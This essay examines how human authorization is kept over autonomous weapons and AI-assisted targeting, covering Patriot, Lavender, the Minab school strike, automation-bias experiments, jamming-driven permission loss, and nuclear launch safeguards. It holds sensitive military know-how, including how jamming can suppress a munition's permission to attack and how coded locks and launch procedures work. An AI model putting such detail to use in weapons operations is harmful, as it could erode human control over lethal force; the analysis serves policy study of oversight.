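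A three-part series in International Law Studies, summarized in Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, makes the argument more carefully. The series treats human control as a chain of decisions by developers, commanders and operators. Developers choose the training data and design the operator's screen, and if the data are unrepresentative, the weapon may systematically misidentify targets. Commanders decide where, for how long and against what to use the weapon, though they rarely know fully how it will perform or how the surroundings will change. Operators guide the weapon, observe it and end engagements, but in some ways they have the least control, because they tire and the weapon may act faster than they can. The series concludes that the limits a commander sets can matter more than a last-minute intervention, and that governments should specify who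 exercises judgment, when and how.

This explains where mistakes come from more persuasively than it explains authorization. Suppose a developer chose the training images well, a commander set sensible limits, and the operator's screen then went blank. Several people have made sound decisions, but nobody has decided to attack the truck that the weapon is about to hit. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input in earlier phases "cannot substitute for this control in use". It suggests that militaries may have to design and use autonomous systems at human speed.

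The philosophical paper *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) distinguishes systems that extend a user's will from systems onto which the user offloads it, and argues that a weapon can extend its user's will with nobody in the loop. A torpedo sent after one particular warship seems to do so. That is much harder to say of a drone ordered to attack whatever looks hostile, because its user had not decided what to attack.

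### Advance control directives

The philosopher S. Kate Devitt proposes a method for commanders to make early decisions more carefully, in a separate chapter also titled *Meaningful Human Command*. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. An "advance control directive" would record what a commander authorizes an autonomous system to do when people cannot intervene, either because they have lost contact or because the system acts too fast or too slowly for them to follow.

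Before signing, the commander would work through the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. The simulation would slow a cyber engagement and speed up a long undersea patrol so that she could judge both at a human pace. She would need to know how the system reasons, what makes it halt and how to interpret probabilities. The quality of the information matters, as it does for a patient's consent. In Devitt's view, a commander could not be morally responsible for the result if others had given her only the facts that suited their agenda.

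Devitt lists nine things a directive might contain:

- the system's capabilities and vulnerabilities
- the terrain, weather and other conditions it is suited to
- the missions the commander authorizes, and their parameters
- the legal obligations that apply
- the commander's goals, values and tolerance for risk
- who is responsible for which functions
- safety procedures
- plans for recovering a damaged system
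- the records it must keep for later review

The list has no separate entry for an expiry time or for revocation, though the mission parameters could include both. Devitt argues that if an autonomous weapon is justified, it should have a directive that others can scrutinize. She does not argue that any particular weapon is justified.

Devitt acknowledges considerable evidence that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and in ways nobody planned for. She answers that designers can limit a machine to the functions for which planning works, and that the machine will not change its mind about the agreement.

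Another weakness in the analogy seems more serious. In a hospital, a relative or a doctor considers whether the directive fits what has happened. A weapon out of contact has to do this itself, by comparing its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive. This could go wrong, as in Devitt's example of a sensor that reports 95 percent confidence that it has found a truck when the enemy has set out cardboard cutouts of wheels. A directive could improve the decision before launch and give investigators something to examine afterwards, but it cannot provide a person to judge whether it fits what the weapon encounters.

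### When the facts change after approval

Under the law of war, whether a strike is lawful depends on the facts at the time. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires that destroying an object offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A house may be a lawful target while enemy soldiers are using it and stop being one when they leave. Attackers must also do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

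Boulanin and colleagues conclude that people need to supervise autonomous weapons, and be able to intervene, in all but the most static and predictable surroundings. They accept that a user may sometimes rely on earlier assumptions when the targets, such as warships or incoming missiles, are military by nature and certain to remain so. They would not accept this for a bridge, because its status depends on who is using it.

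The study acknowledges that some experts disagree and think better technology could eventually overcome such problems, so that a sufficiently capable weapon would need less control from its user during an attack. Both camps at the workshop behind the study still agreed on a practical minimum: limits on how and where the weapon operates, and some means for people to supervise it.

Boulanin and colleagues say an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, because from then on anyone in the area who fits the target profile is in danger. Others say it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. If activation starts the attack, a drone with a 24-hour operating window carries out a 24-hour attack, and the duty to cancel lasts the full 24 hours.

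But the law requires only feasible precautions, and a commander whose radio link has failed cannot cancel an attack. A defender of advance approval could therefore argue that she has broken no rule. The better answer, at least if she expected to lose the link, is that her duty of precaution already applied when she chose the weapon. Attackers must take feasible precautions in that choice too, and she chose a weapon she would not be able to recall, for a place where the facts were likely to change.

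The other main objection is that an envelope may exclude almost nothing. A general could permit strikes on "any hostile vehicle" anywhere in a country until the war ends. The signature would be genuine, the approval would not have expired, and the lock would allow strikes only within the approved limits, so the military could report that a human had authorized every strike.

### One munition, two envelopes

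A made-up example shows how quickly an envelope can grow. An officer sends out the same type of loitering munition on two days, each time to find and destroy a rocket truck. On Monday she approves an envelope of 1 square kilometer for 10 minutes. On Tuesday she approves 400 square kilometers, a square 20 kilometers on each side, for 24 hours. Multiplying area by time gives a rough measure of what each approval covers:

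- Monday: 1 km² × 10 minutes = 10 km²-minutes
- Tuesday: 400 km² × 1,440 minutes = 576,000 km²-minutes

Tuesday's approval covers 57,600 times as much, because the area is 400 times larger and the period 144 times longer.

On Monday the officer can view the whole area on video before she signs. If it contains one rocket truck and nothing similar, she can fairly say that she chose that truck. On Tuesday she cannot inspect everything, and vehicles will drive in and out long after she has signed. She has chosen a type of truck, and the software will choose which one to hit.

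Suppose also that a farm truck the software would mistake for a rocket launcher appears briefly in each square kilometer about once a week. On average, Monday's envelope would contain 0.001 such trucks and Tuesday's about 57.

One munition, however, could not watch all 400 square kilometers at once. If its camera covered 1 square kilometer at a time, it would observe 144 times as much on Tuesday as on Monday, and its chance of encountering at least one of the farm trucks would rise from 0.1 percent to about 13 percent. The 57,600 figure therefore measures how much the officer permitted, which is far more than one munition could use. A swarm of 400 could cover the whole area, and her single signature would then expose all 57 or so farm trucks to attack.

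The measure is also crude because it treats 400 square kilometers for 10 minutes as equal to 1 square kilometer for almost three days. An officer can survey a large area just before an attack, but cannot observe in advance what will happen in a small one over the next three days. The measure also ignores what is in the area. A square kilometer of a city may hold thousands of people, while 400 square kilometers of ocean may hold one warship. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, proposes to test human control by time, geography and "discernment", but multiplying area by time leaves out discernment. A legal maximum in square-kilometer-minutes would therefore make little sense. But an authorization record could usefully state the area, duration and number of strikes allowed, so that a reviewer could see at once whether an officer had approved a mission like Monday's or one like Tuesday's.

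### Matching control to the mission and the place

A middle position lets the required human role depend on what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works. One such scheme adapts the roboticist Noel Sharkey's five levels of control. It requires the two highest levels by default and allows lower ones only where states have agreed on an exception.

| Level | Who does what | When the scheme would allow it |
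|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Always |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | Always |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Planned strikes, where the person confirms that nothing has changed; attacks on people or crewed targets in places without civilians |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can override it | Defense against objects, such as incoming missiles |
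| 5 | Software selects and attacks toward goals that people set beforehand | Only if the area and time are so small that each choice of target is reliably traceable to a person |

The scheme also calls for more human control over weapons that loiter, swarm or use learned decision-making, because these features make them harder to predict. Tuesday's envelope would clearly fail. Monday's might be small enough for the narrow exception at level 5, though the munition's ability to loiter would weigh against allowing it. ICRAC is stricter, at least in principle. It calls level 5 unacceptable and wants a commander to have full awareness of the target area when starting a specific attack.

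Some militaries already vary control in this way. Britain's Brimstone missile had a mode in which it searched for targets inside a "kill box" its operator had marked out. This mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that a person could guide to a chosen target by laser. *Machines Under Command*, an opinion article in The American Mind, argues that the environment should determine how an autonomous weapon operates, and that in downtown Tehran it should be under "weapons hold", which requires a person to authorize each engagement.

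The graded scheme's best feature is that the stricter levels would continue to apply if states could not agree on an exception. But the scheme would bind only the states that accepted it, and the United States has resisted fixed thresholds. At the UN talks in March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, several states wanted binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life cycle, and the United States again declined to follow them. Even that language could be disputed, because it might require human control at every stage, or a government might argue that plenty of control during design makes up for having little during an attack.

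### Losing permission and getting it back

Even a well-chosen envelope depends on the weapon's ability to establish where it is and what its sensors have detected. In a second article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli considers what should happen when an enemy interferes with that ability. In the scenario, a loitering munition is inside its approved envelope when its radio link drops, satellite navigation becomes unreliable and smoke obscures the view. The software correctly withdraws the munition's permission to attack. Then the link flickers back, or the camera holds a target steady for a few seconds. If the software restores permission as readily as it withdrew it, the munition may regain full permission after one good reading.

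Oktenli's rule is to "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". Engineers use a similar principle, called hysteresis, in thermostats, which would otherwise switch the heating on and off whenever a room hovered around the set temperature. For a weapon, he proposes a process in four parts:

1. Before fielding, designers list the evidence the weapon needs for each kind of action. Navigating might need only a reliable position, while an attack might also need a confirmed target identity and recent data from several sensors. Lawyers and commanders can then review the list.
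2. Designers write separate rules for losing and regaining permission. A failure of required evidence takes effect at once, but recovery needs good evidence that persists, independent confirmation, a new instruction from the operator, or some combination of these.
3. The weapon ties any restored permission to the evidence that justified it. If the target track, the navigation data or the software version changes before the attack, the permission no longer counts.
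4. Testers attack the recovery rule itself. They jam and deceive the weapon while plotting its permissions over time, to find out whether it recovers too early or switches back and forth.

A weapon can regain permission to attack in several ways, but only a new instruction from the operator involves a fresh human decision. Otherwise, the weapon resumes attacking under the commander's original approval, so whoever writes the rule for regaining permission helps decide in advance when it may use force.

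The rule's drawback is that an enemy can create a safe zone by jamming continuously, since poor signals take away a weapon's permission to attack. Oktenli replies that leaving the permission in place would not defeat the jamming and "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He would have planners decide before the mission what the weapon may still do when its evidence is poor. It might continue to navigate, follow a target, relay data or return to a designated area. It might also attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed, while other targets would need fresh confirmation from outside.

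He also points out that intermittent jamming can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming. Suppose an enemy jams a munition for 7 seconds out of every 10. If permission returned with the first clean reading, the munition would regain it six times a minute, and the enemy could influence the timing. If the munition needed 30 seconds of uninterrupted good data, it would never regain permission under this jamming.

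The recovery time protects people near the target, but it also makes the safe zone easier to maintain, because a short burst of jamming every half minute would keep the munition from attacking. Oktenli's fallback plan reduces this problem but does not solve it. A rocket truck parked beside a jammer would be safe from any munition that needed outside confirmation, though perhaps not from a pilot who could see it. A shorter recovery time would help the attacker but increase the risk of a strike on bad evidence. Oktenli does not propose one figure for all weapons, because a ship's gun facing a wave of missiles needs to recover much faster than a munition circling over a town.

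## What people do when they are asked to approve

An officer asked to approve a strike may examine the target closely or simply press the button, and the authorization record will contain a valid signature either way. Researchers who study such decisions look for two opposite mistakes. Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In algorithm aversion, people prefer their own judgment even when the machine is more reliable.

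### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. (Horowitz is the former official who worked on Directive 3000.09.) Participants had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or switch. Whether the advice was right was random.

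Participants switched 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was about 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and more knowledge corrects this.

Switching was not always a mistake, however, because the adviser was often right. The participants had also classified an average of only 2.65 of the 5 practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, so they had little to lose by taking advice.

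*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a later experiment that measured how often people switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough information to settle the answer. Cadets made this mistake in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the civilians in 9.0 percent. Those figures understate the risk, because in about half the rounds the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. When the AI's advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjustment for practice scores, knowledge of AI and several other differences.

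Kahn and colleagues call this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The result is encouraging, but the cadets' rate is based on only 20 mistakes, and the two groups differed in more than training. The cadets scored 77 percent in the practice rounds, compared with 52 percent for the civilians, and took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove that military education made the difference.

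The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested as when it said testing was still under way. The description made little difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and in real life it would be sensible to trust a tested system more. In the experiment, though, the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets were responding to a claim about the system rather than detecting its errors.

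The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure is doubtful because it seems to include trials in which cadets already had the right answer and kept it. The researchers say they counted only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but the comparison includes 516 cadet trials, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice.

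In some ways the participants also had easier conditions than people in a targeting cell would. Everyone gave an answer before seeing the advice, nobody worked for more than ten rounds, and the AI was wrong half the time. An AI that is nearly always right may be harder to supervise. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

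### Patriot in 2003

The US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. One was a British Tornado jet, which was descending toward its base late on 22 March while a Patriot crew in Kuwait watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot's software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both airmen.

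The British inquiry found that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had little else to check the software against. The jet's identification system did not reply to Patriot's signal, most likely because its power had failed. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider airspace.

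Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* that commanders then added a human step because they wanted a second look before any launch. Units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. This enforced human oversight, because Patriot could track a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

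Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. The officer had performed the required human act without realizing that he was authorizing a launch. A separate firing command that could not be confused with an order to get ready might have prevented this.

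Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war hit allied aircraft. The other nine were against ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged at least eight of them successful and the ninth probably so. No one on the ground died from those missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Because enemy missiles were so rare, two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 flights were enough to make 18 percent of engagements mistakes. The panel noted that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

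*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that operational tests had already revealed the system's tendency to misclassify aircraft. Operators' training emphasized rote drills and did not cover this problem. The crews had been given no reason to doubt the screen, so requiring their approval could not correct the error, and it would be unfair to attribute the Patriot shootdowns simply to their carelessness. *Machine Failing* (2024) likewise treats the shootdowns as accidents caused in part by how the military develops its software.

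For about 20 years, the law had required "positive human control" over such systems. In Hawley's experience, officials were satisfied with little more than a "warm body" at the control station.

### Twenty seconds for each name

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. In an excerpt in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one intelligence source said officers often served only as a "rubber stamp". The source normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male.

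Fortune (2024) adds that Lavender's list reportedly reached 37,000 names and that officers knew the system was only about 90 percent accurate. Ynetnews reports that the accuracy figure came from a random sample and led the army to approve Lavender for extensive use. If the figure was right, about 3,700 people on the list at its longest did not belong there. Checking a target's sex would remove women marked by mistake but would miss every man wrongly marked as a militant.

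The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied the central claims in a reply to the Guardian, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

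*Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) discusses the view of the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan that AI targeting tools are used only at a very preliminary stage, after which legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers examine the recommendations. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They interpret later Washington Post reporting as showing that the errors reflected the confidence level commanders had agreed to accept. But the Post, in a passage reproduced by Slashdot, described Lavender as a machine-learning tool that gives a percentage score for how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group. This is hard to reconcile with the IDF's description of it as a mere database. The Post's sources also said that the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a prediction, but cut this to one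 at the start of the war.

The dispute over review times is harder to settle. The two accounts could both be accurate, because the IDF's statement describes what its directives require and the anonymous officers describe what they did. Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that no outsider can fully verify them unless the army opens its systems. The 20-second figure is best understood as one officer's description of his or her own practice, not a measured average.

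The officers' accounts suggest why people might stop checking. Ynetnews quotes an intelligence officer who said that superiors were always pressing for more targets. Common Dreams quotes a source from the original article who said officers made checks at first. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* stresses that these were not fully autonomous weapons and that people signed off on the strikes. If the reports are right, Israel had a human in the loop throughout, but the approvals involved little judgment.

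### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a US missile strike hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. At least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The school was less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base and had once been inside its compound, but a wall had separated them since sometime between 2013 and 2016.

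US forces hit more than 1,000 targets that day with help from the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to recommend targets and weapons. It uses Anthropic's Claude to rank the targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. An officer may therefore read an argument for the strike written by the same system that proposed it. In Kodathala and colleagues' test of approval screens, language models acting as approvers did much worse when they had only the AI's account to read.

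The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what the public knows comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays their account. They blamed old intelligence and imagery, cuts to civilian-protection staff, and an order for an overwhelming assault that left less time to finalize targets. They also said that some personnel at US Central Command relied too heavily on AI and expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

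Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, the officers relied on the software for a check that Palantir did not think it performed. This is the kind of automation bias in which people miss a problem because the system does not flag it. Kahn and colleagues could not test for it because their participants only responded to advice.

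The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an intelligence analyst identified some of the changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. An officer who checked Maven's proposal against the main database would have found that they agreed, because both still treated the school as a military facility.

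The available reporting does not establish that AI chose the school by itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has said that humans make the final decision on what to strike and when. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether a person had verified this target, and Military Times reported later that month that they were still waiting for an official explanation. Several former military officials have blamed people rather than AI for the strike, because people were responsible for keeping the data current. That seems right about where the error began, but it does not explain why the approval process failed to catch it.

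### A thousand nominations

We can calculate how long it would take to carefully review a list of 1,000 nominated targets, about the number that US forces struck on that first day.

| Time spent on each nomination | Total review time | Reviewers needed to finish in one eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 33 hours | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 21 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 hours | 125 |

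At 20 seconds per target, one person could approve the whole list in a shift. Even ten minutes per target would be manageable in a large campaign. At that pace, Lavender's reported 37,000 names would also be manageable, taking about 6,170 hours, or 39 eight-hour days for a team of 20. The team could have reviewed them with some care if the army had been willing to wait.

Staffing levels may be falling. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding that an Army corps using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Needing fewer staff is the main attraction of such software, but it also leaves fewer people to notice a mistake.

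How well people check depends on the evidence they have as well as the time. In the aircraft experiments, 10 seconds could be enough because the relevant features were on the screen. A reviewer who had only the software's score for a man could not tell whether he was a militant, even with 20 minutes.

The number of errors left after review depends on how many the software makes and what share the reviewers catch:

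remaining errors = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose an AI system nominates 1,000 targets, 10 percent of them wrongly, and human reviewers catch a fifth of the errors. Then 80 of the 100 errors remain. If the reviewers reject nothing else, they approve 980 targets. Every strike then has human approval, but about 8 percent of the approved targets are wrong, compared with 10 percent before review.

Rejecting more targets lowers the share of approved targets that are wrong only if reviewers can tell good nominations from bad ones. Given 1,000 nominations with 100 errors, a reviewer who rejected 100 at random would stop about 10 wrong strikes and 90 legitimate ones, and about 10 percent of the approved targets would still be wrong.

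The number of mistakes also depends on volume. A staff that produced 100 targets a day with a 10 percent error rate and no review would make 10 mistakes a day. If software raised the output to 1,000 at the same error rate, reviewers would have to catch 90 percent of the errors to keep the daily number of mistakes at 10.

### Which remedies help

Independent confirmation is the best-supported safeguard. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with a recommendation and verify it independently. Explanations alone can backfire if they are too simple or too demanding, because they may increase unwarranted trust in the system.

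A second source can catch an error in the first only if it is independent, meaning that it didn't get its information from the first. In the Minab case, a second database that copied its entry from the first would have confirmed the error, while a recent satellite image might have revealed the playground. The second source that the House bill would require for each target would need to be independent in the same way. That requirement would also be hard to maintain under pressure, if the reports are right that Israel halved its own confirmation requirement when the war began.

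The evidence on training is mixed. The cadets' results suggest that it can help, but cadets and civilians were not randomly assigned to their education. Horowitz and Kahn's curve also raises the possibility that a short introductory course would make matters worse by moving people from suspicion of AI to overconfidence in it. Patriot's history shows that training can teach the wrong habit. After 2003 the Army taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not go as planned. He wants longer training that includes difficult cases, and crews who stay in the job long enough to become proficient.

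Another proposal is to show officers the evidence before the AI's recommendation. People who have already chosen an answer should at least notice when the recommendation differs from it. Both aircraft experiments used this order, but neither included a group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show whether the order reduced mistakes. This order would also be hard to apply to a list of nominations. Even if the screen hid the software's reasons and score, an officer would know that a building was on the list because the software had identified it as a target.

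Planting false targets could solve this problem. If one nomination in 20 were an ordinary house inserted on purpose, officers would have a reason to look at each nomination. Airport security software similarly adds images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of luggage. According to Hawley's 2007 study, the Defense Science Board recommended a similar approach for Patriot training, using confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Neither source measured the effect on operators who approve real strikes.

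Planted targets would show how careful officers are, even if they did not make anyone more careful. If officers approved 40 of 50 planted houses, their commander would know that they were catching only a fifth of such errors. The enforcement point would have to block every planted target, whatever the officer decided. The planted cases would also have to resemble the software's real mistakes, because officers who learned to recognize obvious fakes could still miss a school with an outdated label.

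Limits on the rate of approvals address the pressure that officials described in the Iran campaign. Ten reviewers who each worked eight hours and spent ten minutes on a target could approve at most 480 targets a day, and a system could block any more. This would prevent a commander from raising the pace without adding staff. But a reviewer could approve a target after 20 seconds and wait out the rest of the ten minutes, so a limit gives reviewers time to judge without ensuring that they use it. None of the experiments or the Patriot investigations tested such a limit.

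The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how much the two people's mistakes overlap. If each independently catches a fifth of 100 errors, 64 remain, compared with 80 after one review. If both see the same screen and miss the same errors, 80 still remain. People may also defer to each other. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, participants were almost as willing to change their answer for a human analyst as for an AI. A second reviewer should therefore decide before learning the first one's decision, and ideally should have different evidence. Patriot's "second look" in 2003 met neither condition, and it led to a launch because the officer misunderstood what his order would do.

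### People err without AI too

Much of this evidence also supports a case against relying on human approval. In 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. *Machine Failing* lists the shootdown among disasters that flaws in software development contributed to, so the crew's error was probably not the only cause. Still, a rule that the ship could not fire on an aircraft its own system identified as civilian might have saved the passengers.

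Besides the two aircraft that Patriot shot down in the 2003 war, the Defense Science Board describes a US pilot who fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile system. But if defenders had insisted on examining every track at length, they could have let some of the nine ballistic missiles through.

Minab may be the strongest example, because the faulty record seems to have existed before any AI used it. People had failed to update it for years, and planners working without AI could have used the same coordinates. Software that compared old records with recent images might have detected the wall and the playground. After the strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers might have missed, according to a source in the Bloomberg report, as cited by Hindustan Times.

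None of this shows that AI makes targeting safer overall. Researchers would need error rates for comparable strikes planned with and without AI to judge that, and the published accounts of Gaza and Iran do not include them. The examples do support a narrower use of AI, in which it can block a strike but cannot approve one. Each strike would need both human authorization and a clean result from the AI, so a false alarm could cause a delay or a missed target but would not kill anyone by itself. The balance would be different for missile defense, where a missed target can also be deadly.

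Even a machine that can only object may make people less careful. Suppose that officers working alone catch half of 100 wrong targets, so 50 remain. A machine check that catches 40 percent of those would reduce the number to 30. But if the officers came to rely on the check and caught only a fifth of the wrong targets, 80 would reach the machine and 48 would remain. Adding the check would then prevent 2 mistaken strikes instead of 20. Running it only after the officer has signed might reduce this reliance, though officers would still know it was coming.

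## How human authorization of a nuclear launch is enforced

The US military has used coded locks on nuclear weapons since the 1960s, long before software began proposing targets for officers to approve. A missile crew cannot launch on its own initiative because it lacks the codes, which arrive only with an order. Nuclear weapons are therefore the oldest case of human authority built into equipment. But the equipment has never restrained the president, who can order a launch without anyone's agreement.

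### From the president to the launch keys

Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, describes the procedure in detail, partly from interviews with former officials. If satellites and radars detect what looks like an attack, officers bring the president into an emergency conference with advisers. A military aide who is always nearby carries a briefcase, the "football", with communications equipment and a book of prepared strikes. The president can choose one of these, ask for a new plan if time allows, or wait. An order to launch then passes through four steps:

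1. The president contacts a command center, probably the one in the Pentagon, and proves his identity with a code from a plastic card nicknamed the "biscuit".
2. The command center converts the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. It contains the strike plan, the launch time, codes that show the message is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons.
3. Launch crews take a sealed card from a locked safe and compare its codes with those in the message.
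4. If the codes match, the crews unlock the weapons and carry out the launch. Crews of land-based missiles turn their keys at the set time.

The command center needs about a minute to send the launch order. Land-based missiles can launch two minutes after the crews receive it, and submarine missiles after about 15. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight.

A squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers each. When both officers in a crew turn their keys simultaneously, the crew casts one vote, and two votes launch the missiles. Three whole crews could refuse without stopping the launch. Four officers from different crews could stop it, because only one complete crew would remain. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* also describes military aircraft that can launch these missiles if the ground control centers are out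 of action. A submarine launch reportedly needs four people, including the captain.

### What each safeguard blocks

A permissive action link is a device that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming or launching until someone enters a set code. A related control prevents the crews of long-range missiles and heavy bombers from using their weapons without an authorization code sent from outside, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's nuclear handbook.

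The two-person rule applies whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon, even for routine maintenance. At least two screened and trained people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | The human act it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The president's code card | An order from an impostor | The president supplies a code |
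| Message authentication | A forged or altered order | Crew members compare two sets of codes |
| Coded locks | A launch by a crew that has no order | None in itself, because the right code opens the lock whoever or whatever sent it |
| Paired launch keys | A launch by one officer | Two officers turn their keys together |
| Two-person rule | Tampering by one person | A second trained person watches |

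The coded locks do not ensure that a person composed the launch message, since the codes would work just as well if the command center let a program compose it. People would still have to turn the keys. The unlocking codes come from the command center, not from the president's card, so keeping the center from sending a valid message without the president seems to depend largely on its staff and their procedures. Knight-Boyle nevertheless considers the chance of a launch without a presidential order extremely low.

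Modern safety rules require another barrier inside the warhead, mainly to protect against accidents. Two switches, known as stronglinks, isolate the firing system from electrical energy. One lets energy through only after it receives a particular pattern of long and short pulses that signals human intent, and any other pattern makes it lock up. Designers are not allowed to store this pattern in the weapon, so a person has to enter it. The other switch usually lets energy through when sensors detect that the warhead is on its expected flight path. Before the warhead receives these signals, the chance of a nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident.

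Official standards do not require certainty against deliberate misuse. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) requires measures to "prevent" unauthorized launches, but its glossary defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility, without "absolute assurance". The glossary also refers to "absolute control" of nuclear weapons "at all times", which is hard to reconcile with that definition.

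### Submarine missiles and orders given in advance

The first US submarine armed with nuclear ballistic missiles went on patrol in 1960. Knight-Boyle notes that the Department of Defense did not completely remove crews' technical ability to launch without contact with the national command until 1997, when it finished fitting a coded device to the missiles. The department's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) lists coded systems for bombs, cruise missiles and land-based missiles, but none for submarine ballistic missiles. For more than three decades, the requirement for a presidential order on these submarines therefore depended on procedure and on the need for several officers to cooperate.

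No crew is known to have attempted an unauthorized launch, which supports the view that training and discipline can be enough. But crew members were few and carefully screened, and they rarely, if ever, expected to use their weapons, so their record is weaker evidence about troops who attack targets every day.

Presidents also gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. In 1956 Eisenhower allowed air defense forces to use them against bombers attacking the United States. In 1959 he let certain commanders use them to respond to a major attack if they could not reach the president in time. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned in 1961 that a subordinate facing Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative.

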